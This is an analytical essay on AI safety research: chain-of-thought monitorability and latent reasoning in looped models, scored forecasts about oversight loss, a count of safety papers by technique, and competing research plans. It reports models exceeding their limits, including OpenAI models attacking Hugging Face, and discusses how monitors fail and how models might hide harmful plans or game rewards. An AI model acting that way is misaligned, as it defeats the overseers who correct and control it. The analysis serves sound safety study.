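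The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how much a monitor can learn from it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of passes in two Ouro models across eight tasks. Between four and eight passes, the length of the reasoning stayed fairly stable on most tasks, and changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. A developer who wants to know how extra passes affect monitorability therefore has to measure it directly.

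### Scoring the forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, contains the best-known dated forecast. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its model, which lets the model's reasoning carry much more information than text can. After the news about Astra, Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, said that events were moving faster than the scenario. He withdrew the warning after Pachocki's clarification, because this kind of looping seemed to add only a little unwritten reasoning.

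Larsen was right to withdraw it. Astra's reported design has no private memory that carries thoughts from one token to the next. With less than four months left and no public sign of such a system, there is perhaps a 5% chance that a leading developer will confirm one by the end of March, though a developer could deploy one without saying so.

In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) drew on the 25 expert interviews to predict, more broadly, that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) was reporting that many of the relevant properties had weakened, "some faster than we anticipated".

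| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: neuralese with memory at the leading company | April 2025 | March 2027 | Open, but unlikely |
| *Chain of Thought Monitorability*: readable reasoning may be fragile | July 2025 | None | Right |
| *Loss of Oversight*: oversight will probably erode without intervention | May 2026 | None | Right so far, and partly too slow |
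| *Astra is hard to monitor*: monitoring of reasoning is unlikely to last another year unless somebody improves it | September 2026 | September 2027 | Open |

None of these forecasts came with a numerical probability, so they can't be given Brier scores. The 2025 warning was right about the direction, but the cause that OpenAI now considers most important isn't among the four threats it listed. Korbak and colleagues mentioned that models might become able to do more reasoning internally only when discussing their paper's limitations. Someone who had watched only for new architectures would have missed much of the decline.

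Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed a more precise test for whether an AI relies mainly on text. An AI fails if information can pass through more than 100,000 sequential operations without being written as readable words. Roger estimated that GPT-3 performs about 400 of these operations per token, so a looped model of that depth would need 250 passes to reach the limit. If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra is well below the limit. Irving considers the threshold far too generous. AISI's results support him, because the amount of mathematics a model could do without writing rose about sevenfold, yet the result of Roger's test would have stayed the same.

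### What developers decide

Forecasting latent reasoning requires predicting company policy as well as engineering. Developers themselves use readable reasoning to find faults and investigate accidents, so a company could refuse to deploy a more efficient design that reasons latently, even if it worked. OpenAI reportedly did something like this when it limited the looping in Astra. The move from LSTMs to transformers was different, because no developer had a safety reason to keep using LSTMs once transformers worked better.

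Restraint by one company may not be enough to keep models reasoning in readable text. Suppose five developers could adopt latent reasoning, and each has an 80% chance of holding back for another year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%. They probably won't decide independently, since a company that sees a rival gain an advantage is more likely to follow. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, with technical specifications for what counts as readable.

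When OpenAI released Astra, Tomek Korbak, who worked there at the time, said he would like developers to commit jointly to never training a frontier-scale recurrent model that nobody can monitor. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, which would give them a commercial reason to protect it. But a vague promise is hard to enforce. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit.

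Reporting rules could make such promises easier to check. In 2025, Pachocki co-authored a request that developers publish monitorability results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers file these results with the European AI Office. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a format that divides successful monitoring into five successive conditions, with an indicator for each, so that a reader can find the first one that failed.

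### Use it, preserve it or replace it

Models might do much less of their reasoning in readable text a year from now, so safety researchers have to decide how much to invest in methods that depend on reading it. One option is for companies to start monitoring this reasoning now, because even a year of evidence about how and why models misbehave would stay useful afterwards. This favours quick projects over methods that need several years to mature. The main danger is complacency, because once a model can plan harm without writing the plan down, a transcript with no sign of harm is weak evidence that the model is safe.

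Researchers can also try to make the property last longer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training directly for monitorability improved it, in models where it had degraded and in models where it hadn't. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet established how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to get around them. The finding is also in tension with the result from Baker and colleagues, since both approaches put training pressure on what the model writes. But penalizing admissions rewards the model for leaving them out, while a well-designed objective should reward text that helps a monitor predict what the model will do.

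That objective can't recover information that the text never contained, so some researchers want substitutes. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a network's internal values. Both methods would probably need new work for each design, and a translation can be fluent but wrong. The roadmap also calls for tests of which dangerous tasks a model can complete without writing anything down. Those tests require only a setting that turns off written reasoning, so they should work on a looped network with little change. OpenAI has not made that setting public for Astra, but at least one outside tester managed without it by instructing the model not to reason and checking that it used no reasoning tokens.

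## A count of safety papers by AI technique

Safety researchers took up written reasoning quickly but were slow to build tests of reward gaming. Counting papers is one way to find out whether quick or slow responses are more typical. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues analysed documents from nearly half a century and concluded that safety research runs about five years behind the rest of AI research.

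### Artefacts and techniques

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues classify AI research by artefact and by technique. An artefact is a kind of system, defined by what it does, such as an agent or a dialogue system. A technique is a way of building a system, such as reinforcement learning. Some hazards depend on the combination of the two. For example, a classifier is hard to interpret if it is a deep neural network, but much less so if it is a simple decision tree.

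A group of researchers from several disciplines listed possible artefacts independently, then revised the lists until they agreed on ten.

| Artefact | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Perceives and acts in an environment | Self-driving car |
| Estimator | Turns an input into an estimate | Face recognition |
| Provider | Answers requests in a set format | Translation service |
| Dialoguer | Holds a conversation | Virtual tutor |
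| Creator | Makes new things from patterns or examples | Image generator |
| Extractor | Searches a body of knowledge | Expert system, web search engine |
| Organism | Lives off its surroundings and reproduces | Computer worm |
| Optimiser | Finds the best combination within constraints | Train scheduler |
| Swarm | Coordinates independent units | Group of drones |
| Extender | Adds to another system's or a person's abilities | Memory aid for dementia |

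The 14 techniques came mostly from keywords in earlier studies of AI publications. Five cover machine learning: neural networks, reinforcement learning, rule-based learning, parametric methods and a general category. The others are knowledge representation, planning, probabilistic methods, evolutionary methods, combinatorial search, information retrieval, multi-agent systems, language processing and cognitive approaches. The researchers also sorted safety problems into 22 groups, including privacy, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a system fail), off-switch problems and self-modification.

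These categories are too coarse to show some of the changes that matter most to architecture forecasting. LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks, so a switch from one to the other would not show up. Kimi K3 would count as a dialoguer, a creator and an agent at once.

### The five-year lag

The documents came from AI Topics, an archive run by the AAAI. It held about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research and most of the rest were news. A program searched titles, abstracts and other metadata for terms associated with each category, such as "perceptron" for neural networks. A further list of over 100 terms identified the documents related to safety, about 1,500 of which were research.

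Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then compared each category's share of all the research with its share of the safety research, after smoothing both over time. They based the lag on four examples:

| Category | Peak in AI research | Peak in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation (technique) | Mid-1980s | Early 1990s |
| Planning and scheduling (technique) | Late 1990s | A few years later |
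| Extractors (artefact) | Late 1980s | Early 1990s |
| Agents (artefact) | Late 1990s | Early 2000s |

Safety research also concentrated more heavily on the dominant technique than AI research as a whole did. Extractors made up about half of all mentions in AI research in the late 1980s, and more than three quarters in safety research a few years later. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded that safety researchers react to dominant techniques after a delay and neglect the others.

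### Issues tied to one technique

They also counted how many safety papers from 2010 to 2018 mentioned each pair of technique and safety issue. Broad issues such as reliability and privacy appeared with many techniques, but narrower ones appeared with very few. Adversarial attacks appeared only with neural networks, while value alignment and the problem of supervising AI at scale appeared only with RL. Few papers mentioned any safety issue together with probabilistic or evolutionary methods. Among artefacts, agents appeared with by far the widest range of issues.

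The gap in papers on the confinement problem, which is how to keep an AI system inside its limits, turned out to matter. Those papers mostly concerned optimisers, organisms and extractors, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested that dialoguers and other systems might also learn to exceed their limits. Language models have since done so, including the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

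The count also found no link between RL and safe exploration, but this gap probably never existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had discussed safe exploration in RL in 2016, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found a cluster on safe RL, with unsafe exploration among its main concerns. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledged that AI Topics might not cover the venues where such work appears. Its research sources included AAAI conferences, preprints and magazines such as *New Scientist*, but not the proceedings of NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences.

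### How firm is the figure of five years?

The direction of the lag is more believable than its length. A gap between the "late 1990s" and the "early 2000s" could be about one to six years. Elsewhere, the paper describes extractors as becoming very popular around 1990 and agents as dominant in 2000, which would make two of the lags very short. The four examples also amount to only about two independent cases, because expert systems, the best-known extractors of the period, relied on knowledge representation, and planning and agents both peaked in the late 1990s.

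The yearly samples are also small, since about 1,500 safety documents over 48 years is an average of 31 a year. In a sample of 30, a category whose true share is 60% could easily have a measured share anywhere from 42% to 78%. Smoothing reduces this noise but makes the date of a peak less certain.

Keyword matching can also misclassify papers. The researchers put belief revision, which is how a system updates its stored beliefs when new information contradicts them, in the same safety group as failures in unfamiliar conditions. But belief revision was also an ordinary research topic in knowledge representation. Some of the apparent peak in safety papers in the early 1990s may therefore come from specialists in knowledge representation moving from one technical problem to another. Keywords can also miss relevant work. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) rejected keyword search for *SafetyPrompts*,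 their review of safety datasets, because it returned thousands of results and still missed relevant datasets that never mention "safety".

Even a perfectly measured gap between two peaks wouldn't show when safety work began. Suppose safety researchers study systems in proportion to how many are in use. Let A be the amount of research on a technique, U the number of systems in use, k the rate at which research leads to new systems, and τ the average number of years before a system is retired. Then

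dU/dt = kA − U/τ

The number in use rises while kA exceeds U/τ, so it peaks only after research on the technique has started to fall. Safety papers would also peak late, even if researchers examined every new system on the day it appeared.

### Failure or sensible wait

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat the lag as a weakness and contrast AI with engineering, where people more often consider safety from the start. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, however, write that safety research on aircraft, medicines and the internet also developed in reaction to new technology.

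There are good reasons to wait. Most techniques that are popular among researchers never become widespread products, and early work can focus on the wrong threat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, for which many papers studied adversarial attacks that seemed unlikely outside a laboratory. They add that widespread use is a better guide to priorities than popularity in research.

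Few later safety papers draw on systems in use, though, which suggests that researchers weren't waiting to learn from them. Silva and Oduro examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 in *Whose Safety?* (2026) and found that only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues found that research at leading AI companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. One reason may be that outsiders rarely get data on how people use these systems. Waiting still gives researchers a real model to experiment on, but they can have one before the technique is in wide use.

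### Language models after 2020

The newer counts sort papers by safety topic rather than by the technique used to build the AI system, so none of them repeats the 2020 method. Research on generative AI was also still growing in 2025, so there is no peak to compare. But we can look at when safety work began to grow quickly.

The table combines the datasets found by Röttger and colleagues with figures from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

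| Year | New open datasets for language model safety | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 (all years to 2020) | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 16 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 17 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 43 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 59 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | – | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | – | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% |

The number of datasets increased in the year after GPT-3 and again in the year after ChatGPT, and researchers were already publishing data on the safety of dialogue systems in 2019. The number of conference papers rose steeply only in 2024, partly because peer review takes months. That is a delay of less than two years from ChatGPT, about four from GPT-3, and about five from 2019, by which time transformers had become popular in language research. The 2020 paper's starting point is closest to the last of these, so its estimate is surprisingly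 accurate for conference papers.

The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also suggests a substantial delay. They ran their search in November 2023, more than three years after GPT-3. Their map of terms had clusters on safe RL, supervised learning, adversarial attacks and general motivations, but none on language models. However, they didn't search for "language model", and they excluded most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the early work appeared.

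How far safety research has caught up also depends on what counts as safety. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) identified safety papers using keywords that covered topics such as hate speech and factual errors. It found that safety papers at leading machine learning and language conferences more than tripled, from about 600 in 2022 to just over 2,000 in 2025, while generative AI papers grew about tenfold, from about 900 to 9,000.

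Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition, centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, and found a much steeper rise, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 27% of the papers that an earlier study had labelled safety research met their definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts more broadly and finds about 45,000 safety-related articles across the academic literature from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research.

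### Reasoning models and agents

Some safety work on reasoning models preceded their deployment. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) cites two 2023 studies of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. OpenAI released o1 more than a year after those studies, but the studies came a year or more after chain-of-thought prompting became popular.

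The delay for agents seems to have been about one or two years. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) dates the rapid growth of research on language-model agents to the period after 2022. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of the safety of open agent systems, covers 50 papers, 45 of them from 2024 to 2026 and 31 from 2025 alone. Safety work therefore grew at about the time agents became useful. A review of current agents will favour recent papers, so these dates can't establish the delay precisely. But *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which covers agents that change through their memory, tools or workflows, found 104 relevant works from before 2023 among its 683.

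*Clawed and Dangerous* covers 50 papers, of which 37 were preprints. A count limited to conference proceedings would have missed most of these papers or dated them later, so part of any measured lag is a publishing delay.

### What remained rare

The neglect of less popular approaches has changed less than the lag has. Delaney and colleagues classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability. Only two were about "safety by design", the search for alternatives to deep learning that might be fundamentally safer, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. None was mainly about the safety of several AI systems interacting, although AutoGPT had appeared 16 months before the period ended.

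These numbers measure effort only roughly, because companies keep some research private and the study's search rules missed some work DeepMind had published on interacting agents. But the pattern fits the companies' incentives, since better human feedback also makes a chatbot more useful, while an alternative to deep learning probably won't improve next year's product. Delaney and colleagues expected safety by design to progress slowly without outside support. The British government's research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to one version of it, which a count of company papers would not show.

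Academic researchers have also followed the leading companies. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute this partly to the companies' money, computing power and ability to hire researchers, and partly to the pressure to publish, which favours problems where quick progress is likely. Surveys show the same concentration. *Safety at Scale*, for example, sorts safety research by six types of system, much as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had recommended, but all six are large models or agents built on them.

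A subject's share of papers can fall even while the number of papers on it grows. In Silva and Oduro's count, agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decision-making in agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, so the number on agent foundations rose slightly, from six to about eight. The 2020 paper's graphs also showed only shares, so some of the declines in them may likewise be due to growth in the total.

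## Two plans: spread safety research, or follow the current paradigm

Safety researchers have long concentrated on whichever AI designs were already popular. In 2017, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, urged safety teams to spread their work across many assumptions about future AI. By contrast, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan assumes that developers will keep building AI in broadly the same way. Krakovna is one of its 30 authors, so the two plans may be more compatible than they look.

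### Krakovna's portfolio

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) starts from the fact that nobody knows what design, algorithms or objectives advanced AI will have. If teams make different assumptions, some of their work will turn out to be useless, but at least one team is more likely to have prepared for the kind of AI that gets built. Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also argued for a portfolio covering several AI scenarios.

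Krakovna's main question was how similar future systems will be to present ones. Researchers who expect them to be similar will test current systems, because reward gaming in today's agents suggests that future agents will do it more cleverly. Researchers who don't will work from first principles or look for designs that would be safe. She placed industry researchers nearer the first position and MIRI nearer the second. She also pointed out that experiments on current systems can teach general lessons even if future systems differ.

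Her other three questions were about how to solve safety problems. One was how abstract a solution should be. Developers could directly specify obvious, stable preferences such as breathable air, and use more abstract methods for vague ideas such as harm. Some overlap would help, since a system that pollutes the air would then break two rules.

Another was whether to define a concept by hand or have the system learn it from data. One proposal defined an AI's impact by breaking the world into about 20 billion variables, whereas in the human feedback experiments of 2017, an agent learned to do a backflip from people's comparisons. The last was modularity, which ranges from a single network that learns everything to many separately trained parts that can check one another.

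The table lists the assumptions that Krakovna called relatively neglected. The verdicts are judgements based on how AI has developed since.

| Neglected in 2017 | Importance by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future systems have medium similarity to current ones | High. Language models kept neural networks and RL but added a new network and pretraining on text |
| Less popular agent algorithms, such as evolution strategies | Low so far. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods for RL |
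| Modular general systems | Moderate. One network does most tasks, but developers often run several copies as a team |
| More abstract work on side effects, less abstract work on reward hacking | High for reward hacking, where experiments became central. Side effects still lack a definition that works for an agent handling emails and files |
| More use of both hand-written and learned solutions | High for learning, because of human feedback. Developers also write detailed marking rubrics by hand |

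Medium similarity was probably the most useful item. Anyone who took it seriously in 2017 would have asked which safety results would still hold for an agent that began with a lot of knowledge. The gridworld tests later had trouble with such agents. Krakovna was also right that reward hacking needed more experiments, although in 2026 researchers were still complaining about a shortage of public tests.

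But five broad assumptions with no probabilities attached will probably include some that come true. Krakovna considered research worthwhile if it helped to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. By this standard, MIRI's controversial work was useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. She did not say how likely an assumption must be to count as reasonable.

### Google DeepMind's plan

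*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to increase AI capability "for the foreseeable future". It defines the paradigm as using more computation and data, turning these into ability through learning and search, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. The definition also includes the tools and scaffolding around a model.

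Shah and colleagues make this assumption partly because they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want "anytime" methods, which a developer could add to its existing training process at short notice. They also think planning would be infeasible without a basic model of how developers will build AI. This is close to Christiano's case for prosaic alignment, though his case didn't depend on the current approach being the most likely one.

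Their definition is so broad that it would cover a switch from transformers to recurrent networks. Their two examples of paradigms outside it are systems that make minimal use of learning, like the expert systems of the 1980s, and computer emulations of human brains. The assumption is therefore a much safer forecast than Frankle's bet on the transformer, but a safety researcher can learn less from it about what to expect.

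### Evidence that the paradigm will last

Shah and colleagues name two developments that would prove them wrong: progress could stall before AI becomes dangerous, or another paradigm could take over.

Against a stall, they point to the growth of computing. The largest training runs have used about four times as much computation each year since 2010. Mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest, and human genome sequencing grew by a factor of 3.3. They cite a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which concluded that there would probably be enough electricity, chips and data for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. That is 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. At four times a year, such growth takes

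log 10,000 / log 4 ≈ 6.6 years

so the 2030 figure roughly continues the trend from GPT-4's release in 2023.

Better algorithms add to this. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language modelling halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8 times, per year. Combined with the growth in computation, the total gain is about 11 times per year.

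However, the figure for algorithms may also be evidence against continuity. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain up to 2023 to a single change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If rapid progress depends on occasional changes of that size, the evidence that the paradigm will keep improving is also evidence that its network architectures will change.

Shah and colleagues argue against a takeover by a new paradigm because companies have invested heavily in chips, data centres and staff suited to current methods. As long as those methods keep working, a company has little reason to risk money on an unproven alternative. They also see no mature rival. They concede that this argument isn't decisive, because there have been many paradigm shifts in the past and rising costs could make a cheaper approach more attractive.

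Some investors have already backed alternatives. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes Yann LeCun's work on a design called JEPA. JEPA compresses its data into a more abstract state that leaves out unnecessary detail, and predicts in that state instead of predicting the next piece of text. This investment weakens only the argument about incentives, because investment doesn't make a design mature. JEPA also learns from data, so it could replace language models without falsifying DeepMind's assumption.

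The age-based rule that did well on the transformer bets provides a rough check. It gives a 25% chance that something's remaining life will be less than a third of its current age. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates modern deep learning from 2010 and the transformer from 2017. As of 2026, that means a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within about five. The rule doesn't account for the investment that Shah and colleagues emphasise, but these odds are still too high for the whole field to ignore.

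### What depends on the assumption

Shah and colleagues say that if progress stalls, much of their research will become less relevant, but so will the dangers it addresses. A new paradigm would be worse, because many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They set no trigger for doing so, such as a rival design matching a frontier model at equal cost.

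Their methods depend on the paradigm to different degrees. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would happen if developers adopted a very different network that still learned from data.

| Method | What it needs | After a change of network |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight, in which AI helps people find flaws in an AI's work | A model that can explain flaws to people | Probably works if the new system uses language well |
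| Robust training on cases where the model fails | A system that feedback can change | Probably works, with new details |
| Monitoring, with cheap checks first and expensive ones for suspicious cases | Outputs or internal values that a monitor can interpret | Checks on outputs work; checks on internal values need rebuilding |
| Written reasoning that people can check | A model that reasons in text | May fail |
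| Interpretability | Knowledge of the network's internals | Varies by tool |
| Access controls and sandboxes | Control of the surrounding software | Works almost unchanged |

A change could also bring back risks the plan leaves for later, such as goal drift, in which a system's goals shift as it learns during use. Shah and colleagues set this aside partly because current networks give up long sequential computation in exchange for parallel training. They think learning powerful enough to cause serious drift may require a significant architectural innovation.

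Their defences against misuse also rest on the assumption that dangerous abilities will first appear in frontier models built by a few developers. If these abilities came instead from combining many simple components, as in Drexler's services, a criminal could rebuild any component that a company had restricted. Both changes could happen while learning, search and scale remained dominant, so parts of DeepMind's plan could fail even if its official assumption stayed true.

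The plan is for one company, and Shah and colleagues don't recommend it for the whole field. They say slower bets are also worth funding, including agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check systems. Krakovna was writing about how the whole field should divide its work, so someone could consistently support both plans.

### Changes since 2025

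Google DeepMind has given no clear public sign of dropping its assumption. Google's safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, still deal with reward gaming and written reasoning, which are concerns for systems trained by prediction and reward. OpenAI reportedly added looped layers to Astra, but this still fits DeepMind's definition. OpenAI's research on monitors that read internal values is a modest hedge against models' reasoning becoming unreadable.

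The British research agency ARIA made the clearest change. It had backed a different way of building and deploying AI, then moved towards the mainstream. Its programme grew out of one of three prominent research agendas that depend on unusual designs.

### Brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it learns by the same principles as the human brain. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. A model-based system learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan for reward. Byrnes thinks the cortex learns almost everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards, including those behind compassion and justice.

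A programmer who built such a system would have to write its reward function. Byrnes expects a system with the wrong reward function to be callously indifferent to people, and he says nobody knows what the right one would be. He prioritizes designing reward functions and finding out how human social instincts work.

Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years but says it could take more or less time, so no outcome could prove this forecast wrong. His more important forecast is that language models won't become AGI. As an example of what they lack, he gives the ability to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

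He also expects current safety methods to transfer badly to brain-like systems. In his view, language models follow instructions sensibly because most of their ability comes from imitating people, and a brain-like system's would not. Such a system would also keep learning as it ran, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to study its changing goals, and they might lose to a competitor who didn't. DeepMind's plan leaves this goal drift for later.

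If language models become AGI, much of the neuroscience will have little direct use in AI safety. The work on reward functions should keep more of its value, because developers now also use a lot of RL on language models. That trend also weakens Byrnes's sharp contrast between language models and brain-like AI, although language model training still starts with a huge amount of imitation. Brain-like AI might also count as part of the current paradigm as DeepMind defines it, since it would depend on learning and search.

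### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

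They argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's underlying model for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without a failure. A tester might conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but even this is generous, because a car with a true rate of one in a million would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of completing the test without a failure. The tester would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident, and the result would apply only while road conditions stayed similar.

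A proof avoids this problem but depends on the world model. If the verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most ε when the world model is adequate, and the chance that it is inadequate is m, then

chance of harm ≤ ε + m

With ε at one in a million and m at 1%, the overall bound is still about 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to overestimate what could go wrong. Building such a model may be realistic for a power grid, but it is much harder for an assistant that talks to millions of people.

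They forecast that such guarantees could plausibly become feasible without making AI uncompetitive. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led, aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. ARIA (2025) invited applications for a single £18 million grant to develop the specialised machine learning this would need.

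ARIA cancelled the grant before awarding it. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He said a dedicated team had become much less valuable because ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default". The hope for gatekeepers also faded. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

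ARIA's fallback still had considerable value. It moved the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. A proof checker works the same way whatever kind of network wrote the proof, so these tools should transfer to almost any architecture. They could also reduce reward gaming, because a program has to be correct in every case its specification covers, not just the test cases. But secure software is a much smaller goal than guaranteed safe AI. Ammann still lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working after large advances or paradigm changes.

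### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part of the system generates theories that could explain its data, and the other uses them to estimate P(Y | X), the probability that an answer Y is true given a question and context X.

The theories have to separate what people say from what is true. If the training text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", an ordinary language model learns that people write such things. The Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, perhaps because they believed it, and would separately estimate whether it is true.

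Bengio and colleagues also want each question to have a single correct probability, so that the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world. They argue that more computation would make the system safer by bringing it closer to that probability, whereas agents tend to become more dangerous as they become more capable. Their argument depends on the training working as intended, because a real network would only approximate the correct probability.

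They describe strong commercial and military pressure to build agents, and offer Scientist AI as an alternative that researchers and governments could support. They don't forecast that developers will choose it. For a short-term version, they hope to further train an existing frontier model to act as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability of harm from an agent's proposed action and block the action if the estimate is too high. The long-term version would need a new training method from the start.

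This fallback is useful even if agents completely dominate deployment, because demand for guardrails would grow with the number of agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that it would offer weaker assurances. A guardrail made from an ordinary model might also share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Bengio and colleagues run the two efforts in parallel so that some safeguard is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives, much like DeepMind's "anytime" approach.

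Keeping the system from becoming an agent may be harder than building it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask it how to reach a goal, carry out its answers and feed back the results. The same loop turned language models into agents. They say that preventing this use of the system would require technical guardrails, security and law.

### Predicting a design and promoting one

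Byrnes is preparing for a design he would rather nobody built. He has compared himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, which doesn't require liking earthquakes. Bengio and colleagues want people to build their design because they think it would be safer. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI are also promoting an approach, but it is more a way of checking and deploying AI than a new network.

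Different evidence bears on the two kinds of work. Suppose a design has probability p of reaching deployment, and preparing for it would be worth V if it did. The expected value of preparing is pV. Promoting the design is worth

Δp × B

where Δp is how much the work raises the design's chances and B is the benefit of having it instead of what developers would otherwise use. If p is 2%, preparation has to be very valuable to be worthwhile. But if promotion could raise 2% to 3%, and the safer design would prevent a catastrophe, promotion might still be an excellent investment. Evidence that companies will probably build agents is therefore a weak objection to Scientist AI. It would be a stronger objection that no realistic amount of research could change what they build.

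History isn't encouraging on that point. Companies built agents despite Karnofsky's argument for building tools instead. Developers do sometimes accept a small disadvantage for the sake of safety, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, but that is much easier than giving up agents. Promoting a safer design probably has the best chance of working when the design is also useful to a company that cares little about safety, which is one reason to start with guardrails and proof tools.

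### What each plan could waste

The strongest objection to following the paradigm is that it leaves the field unprepared for a change, and there may be little time to catch up. Astral Codex Ten argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works, but would try many existing proposals within months if scaling stopped working. Developers spent much of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, but the next design could use today's data centres from the start. If safety researchers were as slow to respond as they were after GPT-3, a new design could become dangerous before they responded.

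Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to improve without large sudden jumps as long as computing and research effort also grow gradually, so researchers should see new risks coming. But designs can change abruptly even while capabilities improve gradually. A new network could score only slightly better than its predecessor and still reason in a form that no existing monitor can read.

Spreading effort has a different drawback, because it assigns scarce researchers to systems that may never exist. If each of Krakovna's four questions has three possible answers, there are 81 combinations. A field of 400 researchers spread evenly across them would have about five people working on each, and most would be preparing for systems nobody builds. Krakovna didn't propose an even split, but her criterion gives no way to choose a better one.

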